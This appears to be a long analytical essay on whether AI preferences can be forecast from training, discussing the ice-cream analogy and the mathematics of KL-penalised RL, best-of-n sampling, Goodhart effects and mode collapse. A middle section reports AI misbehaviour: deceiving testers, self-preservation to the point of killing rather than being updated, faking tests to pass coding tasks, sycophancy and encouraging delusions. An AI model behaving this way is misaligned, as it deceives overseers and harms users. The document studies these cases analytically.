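Yudkowsky had long used ice cream differently in the argument. He presented it as a food with more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could get, so that it overstimulated tastes that evolved in a poorer world. A critic pointed out that this was false, because our ancestors had honey and animal fat. An equal mixture of the two is about 41 percent sugar and 50 percent fat, while ice cream is about 20 percent sugar and 10 percent fat. A mixture of 30 parts honey to 70 parts fat has more sugar, fat and salt than ice cream.

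Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought it made the analogy stronger, because people prefer ice cream frozen rather than melted, and nothing obvious about ancestral life would suggest that. He then made honeyed fat the aliens' wrong guess. The episode also shows how unreliable retrodiction can be, since the old explanation of ice cream sounded obvious for years but was wrong about the ingredients of a familiar food.

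In November 2025 a blogger tested the aliens' guess by serving bear fat with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers to about ten people at a writing residency called Inkhaven. He used rendered fat instead of raw to avoid parasites. Six of the guests scored the snack and ice cream out of 10 in a survey. Three scored ice cream higher, two scored the snack higher, and one gave both a 10. Nobody gave the snack less than 7, and both foods averaged 8.5. The blogger gave the snack a 6 or 7 and thought it would work better as an appetiser than as a dessert.

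Six answers are too few to show which food people prefer, and most of the biases favoured the snack. Everyone who answered had chosen to try bear fat and then stayed to fill in a form. They compared something new and carefully prepared with their memory of ordinary ice cream. Most of them probably knew the argument, and Yudkowsky suspected that some had enjoyed proving him wrong. He also asked why nobody sells the snack if a third of people like it better than ice cream. Bears are hard to farm, but beef tallow and lard are cheap, and neither has become popular as a treat with honey and salt.

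Even so, the tasting helps separate three predictions that the story doesn't distinguish. The aliens could be predicting that humans would enjoy the snack, that they would choose it over other foods, or that they would mass-produce it. They seem to have predicted enjoyment well, at least for these guests, but they were wrong about mass production. The survey provides little evidence about which food people would choose, because nobody had both in front of them. One reader proposed settling that with two free stalls in a public place, one for each food, and offered to bet on the ice cream.

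The original story would not support the argument if people preferred the bear fat and ate ice cream only because cows are easier to keep. Richer and more capable humans would then switch to bear fat, and the aliens' prediction would become more accurate as constraints fell away. The argument depends on the opposite case, in which an agent looks predictable while its options are limited and becomes unpredictable when they widen.

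Defenders of the argument reply that neither food is what people would choose without constraints. Humans who could design any food and alter their own taste buds would probably pick something much stranger, and might give up physical food for simulated meals. This reply is fair, so the tasting cannot refute the argument. But ice cream is also poor evidence for the argument, because people chose it under tight limits of cost, farming and refrigeration. A real test would require the food of the far future, which nobody has seen yet.

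### What better-informed aliens could work out

Aliens could have ruled out bear fat by thinking for a few more minutes. Only about a tenth of the energy in food becomes part of the animal that eats it, and this loss happens again when one animal eats another. Bears eat both plants and animals, so producing bear fat takes more plants than producing the fat of a grazing animal. Bears are also dangerous and difficult to fence in. Milk takes even fewer plants to produce than a grazing animal's fat, because the farmer doesn't have to kill the animal to get it. Pure fat in large amounts makes many people feel sick, while the fat in cream is already mixed with water and easier to digest. These facts point towards cream from a domesticated herbivore, sweetened with sugar from plants.

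People may find these reasons because they already know the answer. One reader asked the main proponent of this reasoning to predict some other odd feature of the evolved world that he didn't already know about. He declined, saying that predicting from first principles over a million years was the wrong exercise and that his own method was to take one step at a time. Thousands of years passed between the first herds and the first ice cream shops, and aliens who kept watching could have noticed early on that people liked cream better than rendered fat.

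Even careful aliens would struggle to predict the details. To predict chocolate ice cream, they would need to know which plants make compounds that affect insects, and that some of these compounds also affect human nerves. To predict that ice cream would outsell milkshakes and frozen yoghurt, they might need to know about historical accidents that have little to do with taste.

The objection therefore succeeds against the strongest form of the claim, that nobody could get close. With better information, the aliens would predict something like sweet cream instead of bear fat, though probably not ice cream. Whether the remaining error matters depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who wants to know whether humans will enjoy rich desserts can ignore it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an AI's equivalent of the difference between honeyed fat and ice cream could determine whether the world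 still has people in it, in which case a close forecast would not help.

### Evolution, childhood and dog breeding

The story depends on a comparison between training and evolution, which many critics reject. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argues that training is more like a person's learning within a lifetime. Evolution produced the brain's reward system and general way of learning. A person then eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to seek it out. On this view, people like ice cream because their training rewarded them for eating it, so the example doesn't show a learner departing from its training. Pope's practical lesson is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

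Barnett and colleagues think training a network is more like lifetime learning than evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing of what an animal learns. Training directly adjusts every parameter in a network, much as learning changes the connections in a brain that produce behaviour. Their example is someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest. One can predict very reliably that this person will think so too.

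The example is convincing for the choice that the culture taught, but less so for a choice that the culture never discussed. A merchant who may not charge interest can sell a customer some cloth on credit and immediately buy it back for less cash, leaving the customer with money and a larger debt. People brought up to condemn interest have disagreed for centuries about contracts like this, so a forecaster who knew their upbringing couldn't reliably predict what one of them would decide.

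A reader who defended Yudkowsky against Pope made a similar point about AI. Developers can decide what to reward during training, but once a model is deployed and keeps learning, they no longer choose its experiences. The reader compared this to evolution, which could set up a reward system but not control what would trigger it. Pope answered that he counts a person's lifetime as the training data, and that evolution works so differently from deep learning that its results are almost useless for predicting AI. Another reader suggested that a deployed model need not learn from its surroundings at all, because developers could record unexpected events, add them to a simulator and retrain the model there.

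*IABIED Book Review* finds one real similarity between present training methods and evolution. When developers train a model on human ratings, they often train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. The reward model resembles the inherited reward system, and the assistant's training resembles a lifetime of learning. If the reward model gives too high a score to something people would dislike, the assistant can learn to produce it. The similarity is limited because developers can inspect what the assistant does and replace the reward model, while evolution took many generations to adjust anything.

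Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders choose what they select for. He imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks the resulting humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across today's range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully kept the breeding going, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities. This forecast, which he calls tentative, is much more moderate than the one from natural selection.

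Later writers have added detail to the comparison with dogs. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and they have a strong oxytocin response to seeing a human face. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Someone who knew what breeders wanted could have predicted much of this, at least in outline.

But the same comparison also shows how a successful forecast could fail when the options widen. Dogs have only ever had human owners to choose from, so ten thousand years of breeding never tested whether they love humans or something that humans happen to provide. An immensely capable dog might be able to build a better owner, one that never went to work and never tired of throwing a ball. In breeding, as in evolution, different preferences can lead to the same choices among all the old options.

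A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gave another reason for doubt. Tigers are bright orange because their prey have trouble telling orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them conspicuous to humans, whose eyesight did not affect that selection. Deliberate breeding has side effects too, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs. The staff member said that breeders start with an animal whose traits they know, while AI developers start with something much less constrained.

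That last point is less certain than it seems. A developer also has far more control than a breeder, since a network can learn English from examples, but nobody could breed a dog to speak it by choosing among puppies. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters without having to wait for a useful mutation. Even so, the tiger example shows why forecasts are likely to fail on features that the training never measured. A forecaster who lists what was measured can at least say where to expect errors. None of these comparisons settles how a language model will choose, but breeding seems the most useful because it includes both the developer's control and the gaps in it.

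### Strange behaviour as evidence of alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that present models already show the sort of preferences they warn about. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the book's supplement, they contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one that has odder drives which lead to helpfulness under normal conditions. Both would behave well in ordinary use, so one has to look at unusual cases to tell them apart. They list six:

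- An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals in tests, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic considered the final version roughly in line with other models.
- In a fictional scenario that Anthropic set up, nine out of ten models acted out a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where it was harder to notice.
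- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases with tragic results.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human. Hitler was a person, and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. They conclude that every item fits "human drives" better than alien ones. This agrees with the persona selection model, which holds that a network mostly simulates characters from human text, sometimes badly. They also note that most chatbots, like most people, rarely behave this way.

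The reply works well for Grok, and for the blackmail and murder scenarios, which read like thriller plots and so encourage the model to act like a character in one. It works less well as a general theory, because almost any harmful act has a human precedent. Barnett and colleagues criticise the book for explaining behaviour only after the fact, but their own reading has the same weakness until someone uses it to predict which human failing a model will show next.

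Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the delusions at most length. Models readily say, when asked, that feeding a vulnerable person's delusions is harmful, but some do it hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a model may lose access to what it knows in a long exchange. They think it more likely that training gave it a peculiar mixture of aims, perhaps including a certain kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat rhythm in its replies. An attachment to upbeat rhythm would be a truly alien drive, but a forecaster could have expected training on users' ratings to produce a pull towards satisfying users. So the best example on the list may show that a model has the wrong aim without showing that the aim was unforeseeable.

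The same page also lists examples that fit the human reading less well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. GPT-5 sometimes writes prose full of tortured metaphors that human readers find terrible and other language models rate highly. The Minecraft case still resembles a familiar character, the literal-minded robot of science fiction. The prose looks more like Mink's taste in conversation, because models seem to share a liking that people don't. But a plainer explanation is that a model may have learned that critics praise striking metaphors without learning to tell good ones from bad, which would make it a poor imitation of a critic.

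Jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules, also bring out bizarre behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign of what the model is like beneath its polite behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect future AIs to operate in environments where inputs are chosen to make them fail. Their argument is the stronger one where preferences are concerned, because when people search through many inputs for one that makes a system fail, finding it shows that such an input exists, but not that the system would seek it out.

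Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general answer to the human reading in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, where they imagine an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She doesn't become drunk herself, and her predictions would get worse if she did. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts many different people need not resemble any of them.

This is persuasive about the machinery, and the persona selection model also distinguishes the network from its characters. But the comparison is misleading about what is behind the performance. An actress had her own tastes and plans before she took the role, and she goes back to them afterward. A network has no earlier life, so if it has preferences of its own, some part of its training must have produced them, and the comparison gives no reason to think that any did. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say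 that language models are noisy evidence, that role-playing is only a simple alternative to taking a model at its word, and that lessons from present models may not apply to much more capable ones.

An experiment could separate the two readings by looking for a preference that belongs to no character. Researchers would have a model play many different roles and, in each one, offer it something that people have no use for, such as the meaningless strings in the story of Mink, in exchange for giving up a task it normally prefers. If the human reading is right, the model's choices should change with the role, and odd choices should be scattered and become rarer as models get better at portraying people. If the model has an alien drive, it should make this trade for the same odd thing in every role, and better models should find more effective ways of getting it.

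For such a test, researchers would need to write down their predictions in advance, including a list of the roles whose human counterparts might plausibly want the thing on offer. They would also need to rule out that post-training had simply rewarded the odd choice. If the model consistently chose the meaningless strings, that would be hard to explain as a badly played character. If it showed no such preference, that would count against such drives in that model, but Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that the researchers had not offered the option it would like best.

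## How a larger set of options changes what gets chosen

The ice cream argument depends on the assumption that a more capable system takes the option it ranks highest. Language models usually sample from a learned probability distribution instead, and extra options affect the two kinds of system very differently.

Suppose a system has ten familiar options and gains a thousand unfamiliar ones with a combined learned probability of 0.001. A system that samples from the learned probabilities will still pick a familiar option 999 times in 1,000, and the relative odds of any two familiar options won't change. A system that searches will score all 1,010 options and choose the one with the highest score. If the scores don't favour familiar options, it will choose an unfamiliar one about 99 percent of the time.

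The sampler's choices are therefore much easier to predict from training data than the searcher's. A forecaster can estimate the sampler's probabilities from the data or the model. To predict the searcher's choice, the forecaster needs to know which unfamiliar option scores best, and the data contain very little about any of those options.

A model's choice can stay predictable when it searches more options. Greedy decoding, for example, is a search for the most probable token, so adding unlikely tokens doesn't change the result. Prediction gets harder when the search scores options by something other than the learned probability, such as a reward.

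### How a reward raises rare options

If reinforcement learning maximised the average reward with no other constraint, the ideal result would be a pure searcher. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best distribution would then put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

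Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution $\pi_0$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the new one, $\pi$, often picks things that were rare under the old one. Training then aims to maximise

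$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of what the best distribution is. Writing $r(x)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(x)/\beta}$ brings everything under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

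The terms $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

With this definition the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second part depends on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best choice. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the old model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The persona selection model applies the same kind of update to characters.

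For two options $a$ and $b$, the total $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The new odds are the old odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. If an option has a reference probability of one in a million and its reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative, then at $\beta = 0.1$ its odds against all the alternatives together are $10^{-6}\times e^{10}$, or about 0.02, and the model picks it about 2 percent of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$ the odds are about 485 to 1, and the model picks it 99.8 percent of the time. The odds are even at a $\beta$ of about 0.072.

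Halving $\beta$ made a rare choice almost certain, even though the training text and the reward stayed the same. A forecaster who knew the text and the reward but not $\beta$ could not tell whether the choice would be rare or almost certain.

The formula makes prediction much easier when two options earn the same reward, because their relative odds then stay exactly as they were in the reference model. For example, a program that cheats to pass a test earns as much as one that passes it legitimately, so how often each appeared before training still determines their relative odds afterward.

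*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which answers concentrate on a few possibilities, because any option with nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the optimum is itself concentrated under common settings, such as a weak penalty. Both are right about the mathematics. In the example, every alternative is still possible at $\beta = 0.05$, but all of them together get 0.2 percent of the probability. The second point matters more for predicting what a model will usually choose.

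Real training may stop well short of the optimum. The model learns only from its own attempts, so it is never rewarded for an option it never tries. An option with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 10 percent chance of appearing at all in 100,000 attempts, unless its probability has already risen for other reasons. The explicit penalty may also matter less than the formula implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen level.

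### Taking the best of many draws

Operators can also search without any further training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the program draws $n$ answers from the reference model, scores each one and keeps the highest. An option with probability $p$ appears at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an option has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up on each draw, the probability that it appears at least once is about 0.0001 with 100 draws and about 0.63 with a million. If it has the highest score of all the options, the program chooses it whenever it appears.

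Best-of-$n$ can make an option at most $n$ times as likely as it was in a single draw, because the program can only choose an option that was drawn. With 100 draws, a one-in-a-million option is chosen at most once in 10,000 trials on average, however high its score. The penalised formula gives forecasters such a limit only if they know $\beta$ and the range of the rewards.

The divergence grows slowly with the number of draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is at most

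$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Earlier work had treated this expression as the exact value. It comes to 3.6 for 100 draws and 12.8 for a million. A model that always picked the one-in-a-million option would have a divergence of 13.8.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that best-of-$n$ is essentially the same as the distribution that beats the reference model most often at a given divergence from it. Drawing more answers therefore has a similar effect to weakening the penalty on divergence.

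The more replies a model gives, the more likely a rare one is to appear at least once, even when nobody selects among them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how risks grow as more people use a model. If a million users each get one reply, the chance that at least one of them sees a one-in-a-million option is 63 percent, although each user's chance is still one in a million. Someone predicting whether a model will ever make a certain choice therefore needs to know how many people will use it, but that number is irrelevant to predicting its usual choice.

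### When a high score is mostly error

A score is usually an imperfect measure of what people want. It can be modeled as $V + X$, where $V$ is an option's true value and $X$ is an error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, then on average half of any high score is error, because the two vary equally.

Suppose each option's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54 and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24, so the winning scores average $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, or 2.18 and 4.58. On average, half of the winning score is true value, about 1.09 with 10 options and 2.29 with 1,000, and the other half is error. In this case, a larger set of options leads to better choices, but the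 average error in the winning score grows by the same amount as the true value.

That gap is a problem even for a forecaster who knows what the developers wanted. The winning option will tend to have the features they wanted, along with whatever features the score overrates. Training data and stated aims help predict the wanted features, but the overrated ones depend on flaws in the scoring that perhaps nobody has noticed.

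The gain can disappear if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as errors get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied how the average true value of the options that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. When errors are normally distributed, an extreme score most likely comes from a very good option with a large error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an ordinary option with an enormous error, so the average true value falls back to that of an option picked at random.

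Their proof needs several conditions. The error and the true value must be independent, and the true value must have a finite average. The errors must be subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed. Very high true values must also be much rarer than equally large errors, so that for some $p > 1$

$$\frac{t^p\,\Pr(V>t)}{\Pr(X>t)} \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

If the errors are instead independent, their probability falls fast enough with size (as it does for normal errors), and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the options that pass the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

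A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed with a finite average, some output distributions have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. A model with such a distribution behaves almost exactly like the reference model but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high reward. A forecast based on the reference model would correctly predict nearly all its choices but miss the few that account for most of the reward. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will necessarily find these distributions, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow.

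They also tested two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. For one of the two, a search for high-scoring strings found only strings with modest rewards that Meta's Llama 2 chat model was extremely unlikely to write. Using the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so these results are encouraging evidence about the two models but show little beyond that.

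Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting the highest-scoring option yields a high-value one, because errors are probably not independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which options of middling value, between −1 and 1, have large, normally distributed errors and all other options have none. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling options, so even the most extreme selection gains little value. They suspect that a similar dependence between error and value explains why Gao and colleagues (2023) saw true quality fall when training pushed the scores of small reward models too high.

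A reward that can only be 0 or 1 has no tail, so it can't cause this failure. It can still be wrong, for example when a faked test result earns a 1.

### How far reinforcement learning has moved present models

Even if an assistant samples only one reply, without searching among alternatives, its training may already have done some of that searching. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far reinforcement learning has moved the model from where it started. Most of the evidence concerns mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and reward the correct ones.

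Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers checked the base model's working by hand on the hardest grade-school problems that it solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

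Smaller checks gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested a base model on 29 problems that it had answered correctly only after training. The base model solved each one within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems with 64 attempts and the trained version solved 19.

These tests can only detect solutions that are fairly common. In 1,024 attempts, a one-in-a-million solution has about a 0.1 percent chance of turning up, so the tests can't distinguish a solution that rare from one the base model could never produce. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collects problems that common base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Several models trained with reinforcement learning did poorly on them too. This makes it less likely that such training regularly promotes very rare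 solutions, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, token by token with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The version trained without a KL penalty gave nearly the same probabilities as the base model at more than 83 percent of positions, and the version with tighter constraints did so at more than 98 percent. Where the probabilities changed noticeably, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for the first version and more than 90 percent for the second.

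For the open models in these studies, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly reweights choices that the base model already made fairly often, so these models are much closer to the sampler than to an unrestricted searcher. This makes it easier to forecast what a model might do, because the base model provides a short list of candidates at each step.

A short list of candidates for each token is less helpful for forecasting a whole reply. If 2 percent of the positions change in a 1,000-token reply, three candidates at each of those 20 positions allow about 3.5 billion combinations. Many of these would lead to the same answer, but an early change alters everything that follows.

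Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that changing a few token choices can have a large effect on a model's answers. They had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems and substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4 percent of the time. Accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3, and the replies became nearly twice as long. Making the base model begin with "Alright", with no other changes, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent.

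Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same gain from the base model alone, by sampling in a way that made its likely replies even more likely, but this gave no consistent improvement on these problems. The method left more replies without a final answer, so it may have failed for practical reasons. Still, the result suggests that a forecaster can't predict the trained model just by amplifying the base model's tendencies, and has to know which few decisions the reward changed.

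Researchers disagree about how far this conclusion extends. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes one camp that sees reinforcement learning as selection among existing solutions and another that thinks novel tasks and enough training can produce new ones. The first camp has a strong argument, since a model that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce, but developers can work around this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the right sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its base version. Longer training may also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy seemed to level off, but 2,000 more steps raised it from 30 to 41 percent, and better formatting didn't explain the gain. *What Broke & Why* explicitly leaves open the effect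 of much longer training.

The difficulty of the task may explain part of the disagreement. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to the original model. A close solution is available if the base model can already do the task, but training may have to change the model more if it can't.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) tested this with three small base models on grade-school mathematics. They trained each model both by reinforcement learning and by imitation of worked solutions, then measured how well other models could guess the final answer from part of the reasoning. A Qwen model that could already solve many of the problems stayed as readable under reinforcement learning as under imitation, while Llama and Gemma models that could solve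 almost none became harder to follow under reinforcement learning. This difference fits the explanation, but the comparison doesn't show exactly how far the models moved from their starting points, because imitating worked solutions itself keeps the writing readable.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that a reward for the final answer alone sets no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language. The proof gives little indication of how far it usually drifts. Their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but they cite reports of unreadable passages in the reasoning of much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. These passages are a reason not to assume that the most heavily trained models have stayed as close to their base versions as the open models did.

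They trained each model five times with each method, using the same data but different random seeds. For Llama and Gemma, the versions trained by reinforcement learning followed one another's reasoning less well than the versions trained by imitation did, which suggests that the reinforcement learning runs had diverged. If so, even knowing all the data and the reward would not have been enough to predict how the model from a particular run would write.

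## Why models give the same few answers

Mode collapse means that a model keeps giving the same few answers when many would be valid. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that began from the words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left behind. The request didn't mention a couple or any names.

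A forecaster wants to know whether a model will repeat itself and, separately, whether a different model would also have written about Elara. A model can repeat itself because of something specific to its own training, but if many models give the same answer, their training probably has something in common, such as similar text or raters with similar tastes.

### Where the narrowing could come from

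The simplest explanation is that some answers appear more often in the training text. If half of the relevant passages give one answer, a model that predicts text well should give it about half the time. The base model should therefore already favor common answers, before any post-training.

Raters' preference for familiar wording could narrow the answers further. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to trust text that is easy to read. If raters score familiar replies higher for this reason, post-training will make common answers even more common.

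Post-training can also reward the answers most raters prefer. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer joke A to joke B. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning such comparisons into rewards, sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of the raters' odds. Here the odds are 60 to 40, so the difference is log 1.5. If the jokes were equally likely before training and the penalised reward has β = 0.1, the ideal trained model favours A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. It tells joke A 98 percent of the time, although 40 percent of the raters prefer B. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Xiao and colleagues found that this kind of optimisation amplifies majority-style answers.

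Each cause would affect the assistant's answers differently. If frequency in the training text were the only cause, the assistant would give each answer about as often as the base model does. Raters' preference for familiar wording would widen the gaps in frequency between answers but keep their ranking the same. A reward for consensus could make an answer that was rare in the training text the most common one.

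### A taste for typical text

Zhang and colleagues call the raters' taste typicality bias and model the reward for a reply $y$ as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the reply is apart from its familiarity, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum for a penalised reward gives

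$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

For equally good replies, the last factor is the same and cancels. Post-training then raises the old probabilities to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$, which is above 1 whenever raters favour typical text at all.

Suppose three equally good answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, so $\gamma$ is 5. The fifth powers of the probabilities are 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032. Dividing each by their total gives about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The order stays the same, but the leading answer goes from coming up half the time to about nine times in ten.

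To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still gave higher helpfulness ratings to replies that were more probable under a base model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

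This is good evidence that raters prefer likely text, but it is less clear that they prefer it because it is familiar. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimate doesn't give a value for $\gamma$, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply.

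Their measurements at different stages of training suggest that raters are only part of the cause. They had versions of Tulu 3, an openly released model, continue poems, and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after training on example replies, and 10.8 percent after preference tuning. The first drop came before the model had learned from any comparison between replies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, so Tulu's loss of variety was not inevitable.

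If post-training suppresses the rarer answers without erasing them, a different request might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time. On the poem task, the preference-tuned version of Tulu recovered about two thirds of its base model's diversity.

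Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers at once. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 for plain lists of five and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so adding probabilities mattered more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, or worse. These results show that the model can still give other answers, but not that typicality bias hid them, since a list would also help if consensus rewards had hidden them.

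### When the favourite changes

Ansari's exact probabilities for number choices allow a stricter test of whether typicality bias is the only cause. For numbers between 1 and 30, the post-trained model's favourite differed from its base model's in twelve of the fifteen pairs. Typicality bias alone would have kept each base model's favourite and made the post-trained model choose it more often.

The base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 5 the highest probability, 0.060, and gave 17 only 0.031, slightly less than an even share. Raising these probabilities to the fifth power would make 5 about 29 times as likely as 17, but the post-trained version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. Post-training made 17 less likely in Qwen3 1.7B, whose base version had given it the highest probability, 0.178. After post-training, 17 had a probability of 0.0004 and 15 had 0.993.

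The account could still be right if some numbers really were better answers. Ansari prompted models for a random integer, and most people might find 17 more random-looking than 5 or 20. The reward would then be higher for 17, and when a base model gives the numbers nearly equal probability, even a small difference in reward can determine which one the model picks after post-training. This would help explain why models avoid round numbers only after post-training. But it is a guess, because nobody has shown that raters compared such answers for these models. Ansari suggests that post-training data may reflect human habits of choosing numbers but did not test this.

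Another difficulty is that the formula starts from the reference model, which may already have learned from example replies. Ansari instead started from the base model and prompted it in a different format. The results therefore rule out simple sharpening of the base model's answers, but they don't rule out typicality bias at a later stage.

Sharpening fits the shorter ranges much better. The table shows which number was most often the favourite. Ansari tested most post-trained models with two prompting methods and counted each separately.

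| Range | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 (13 of 16) | 3 (30 of 33) |
| 1–10 | 7 (11 of 16) | 7 (28 of 33) |
| 1–20 | 15 (5 of 16) | 14 (12 of 33) |
| 1–30 | 17 (6 of 16) | 17 (14 of 33) |
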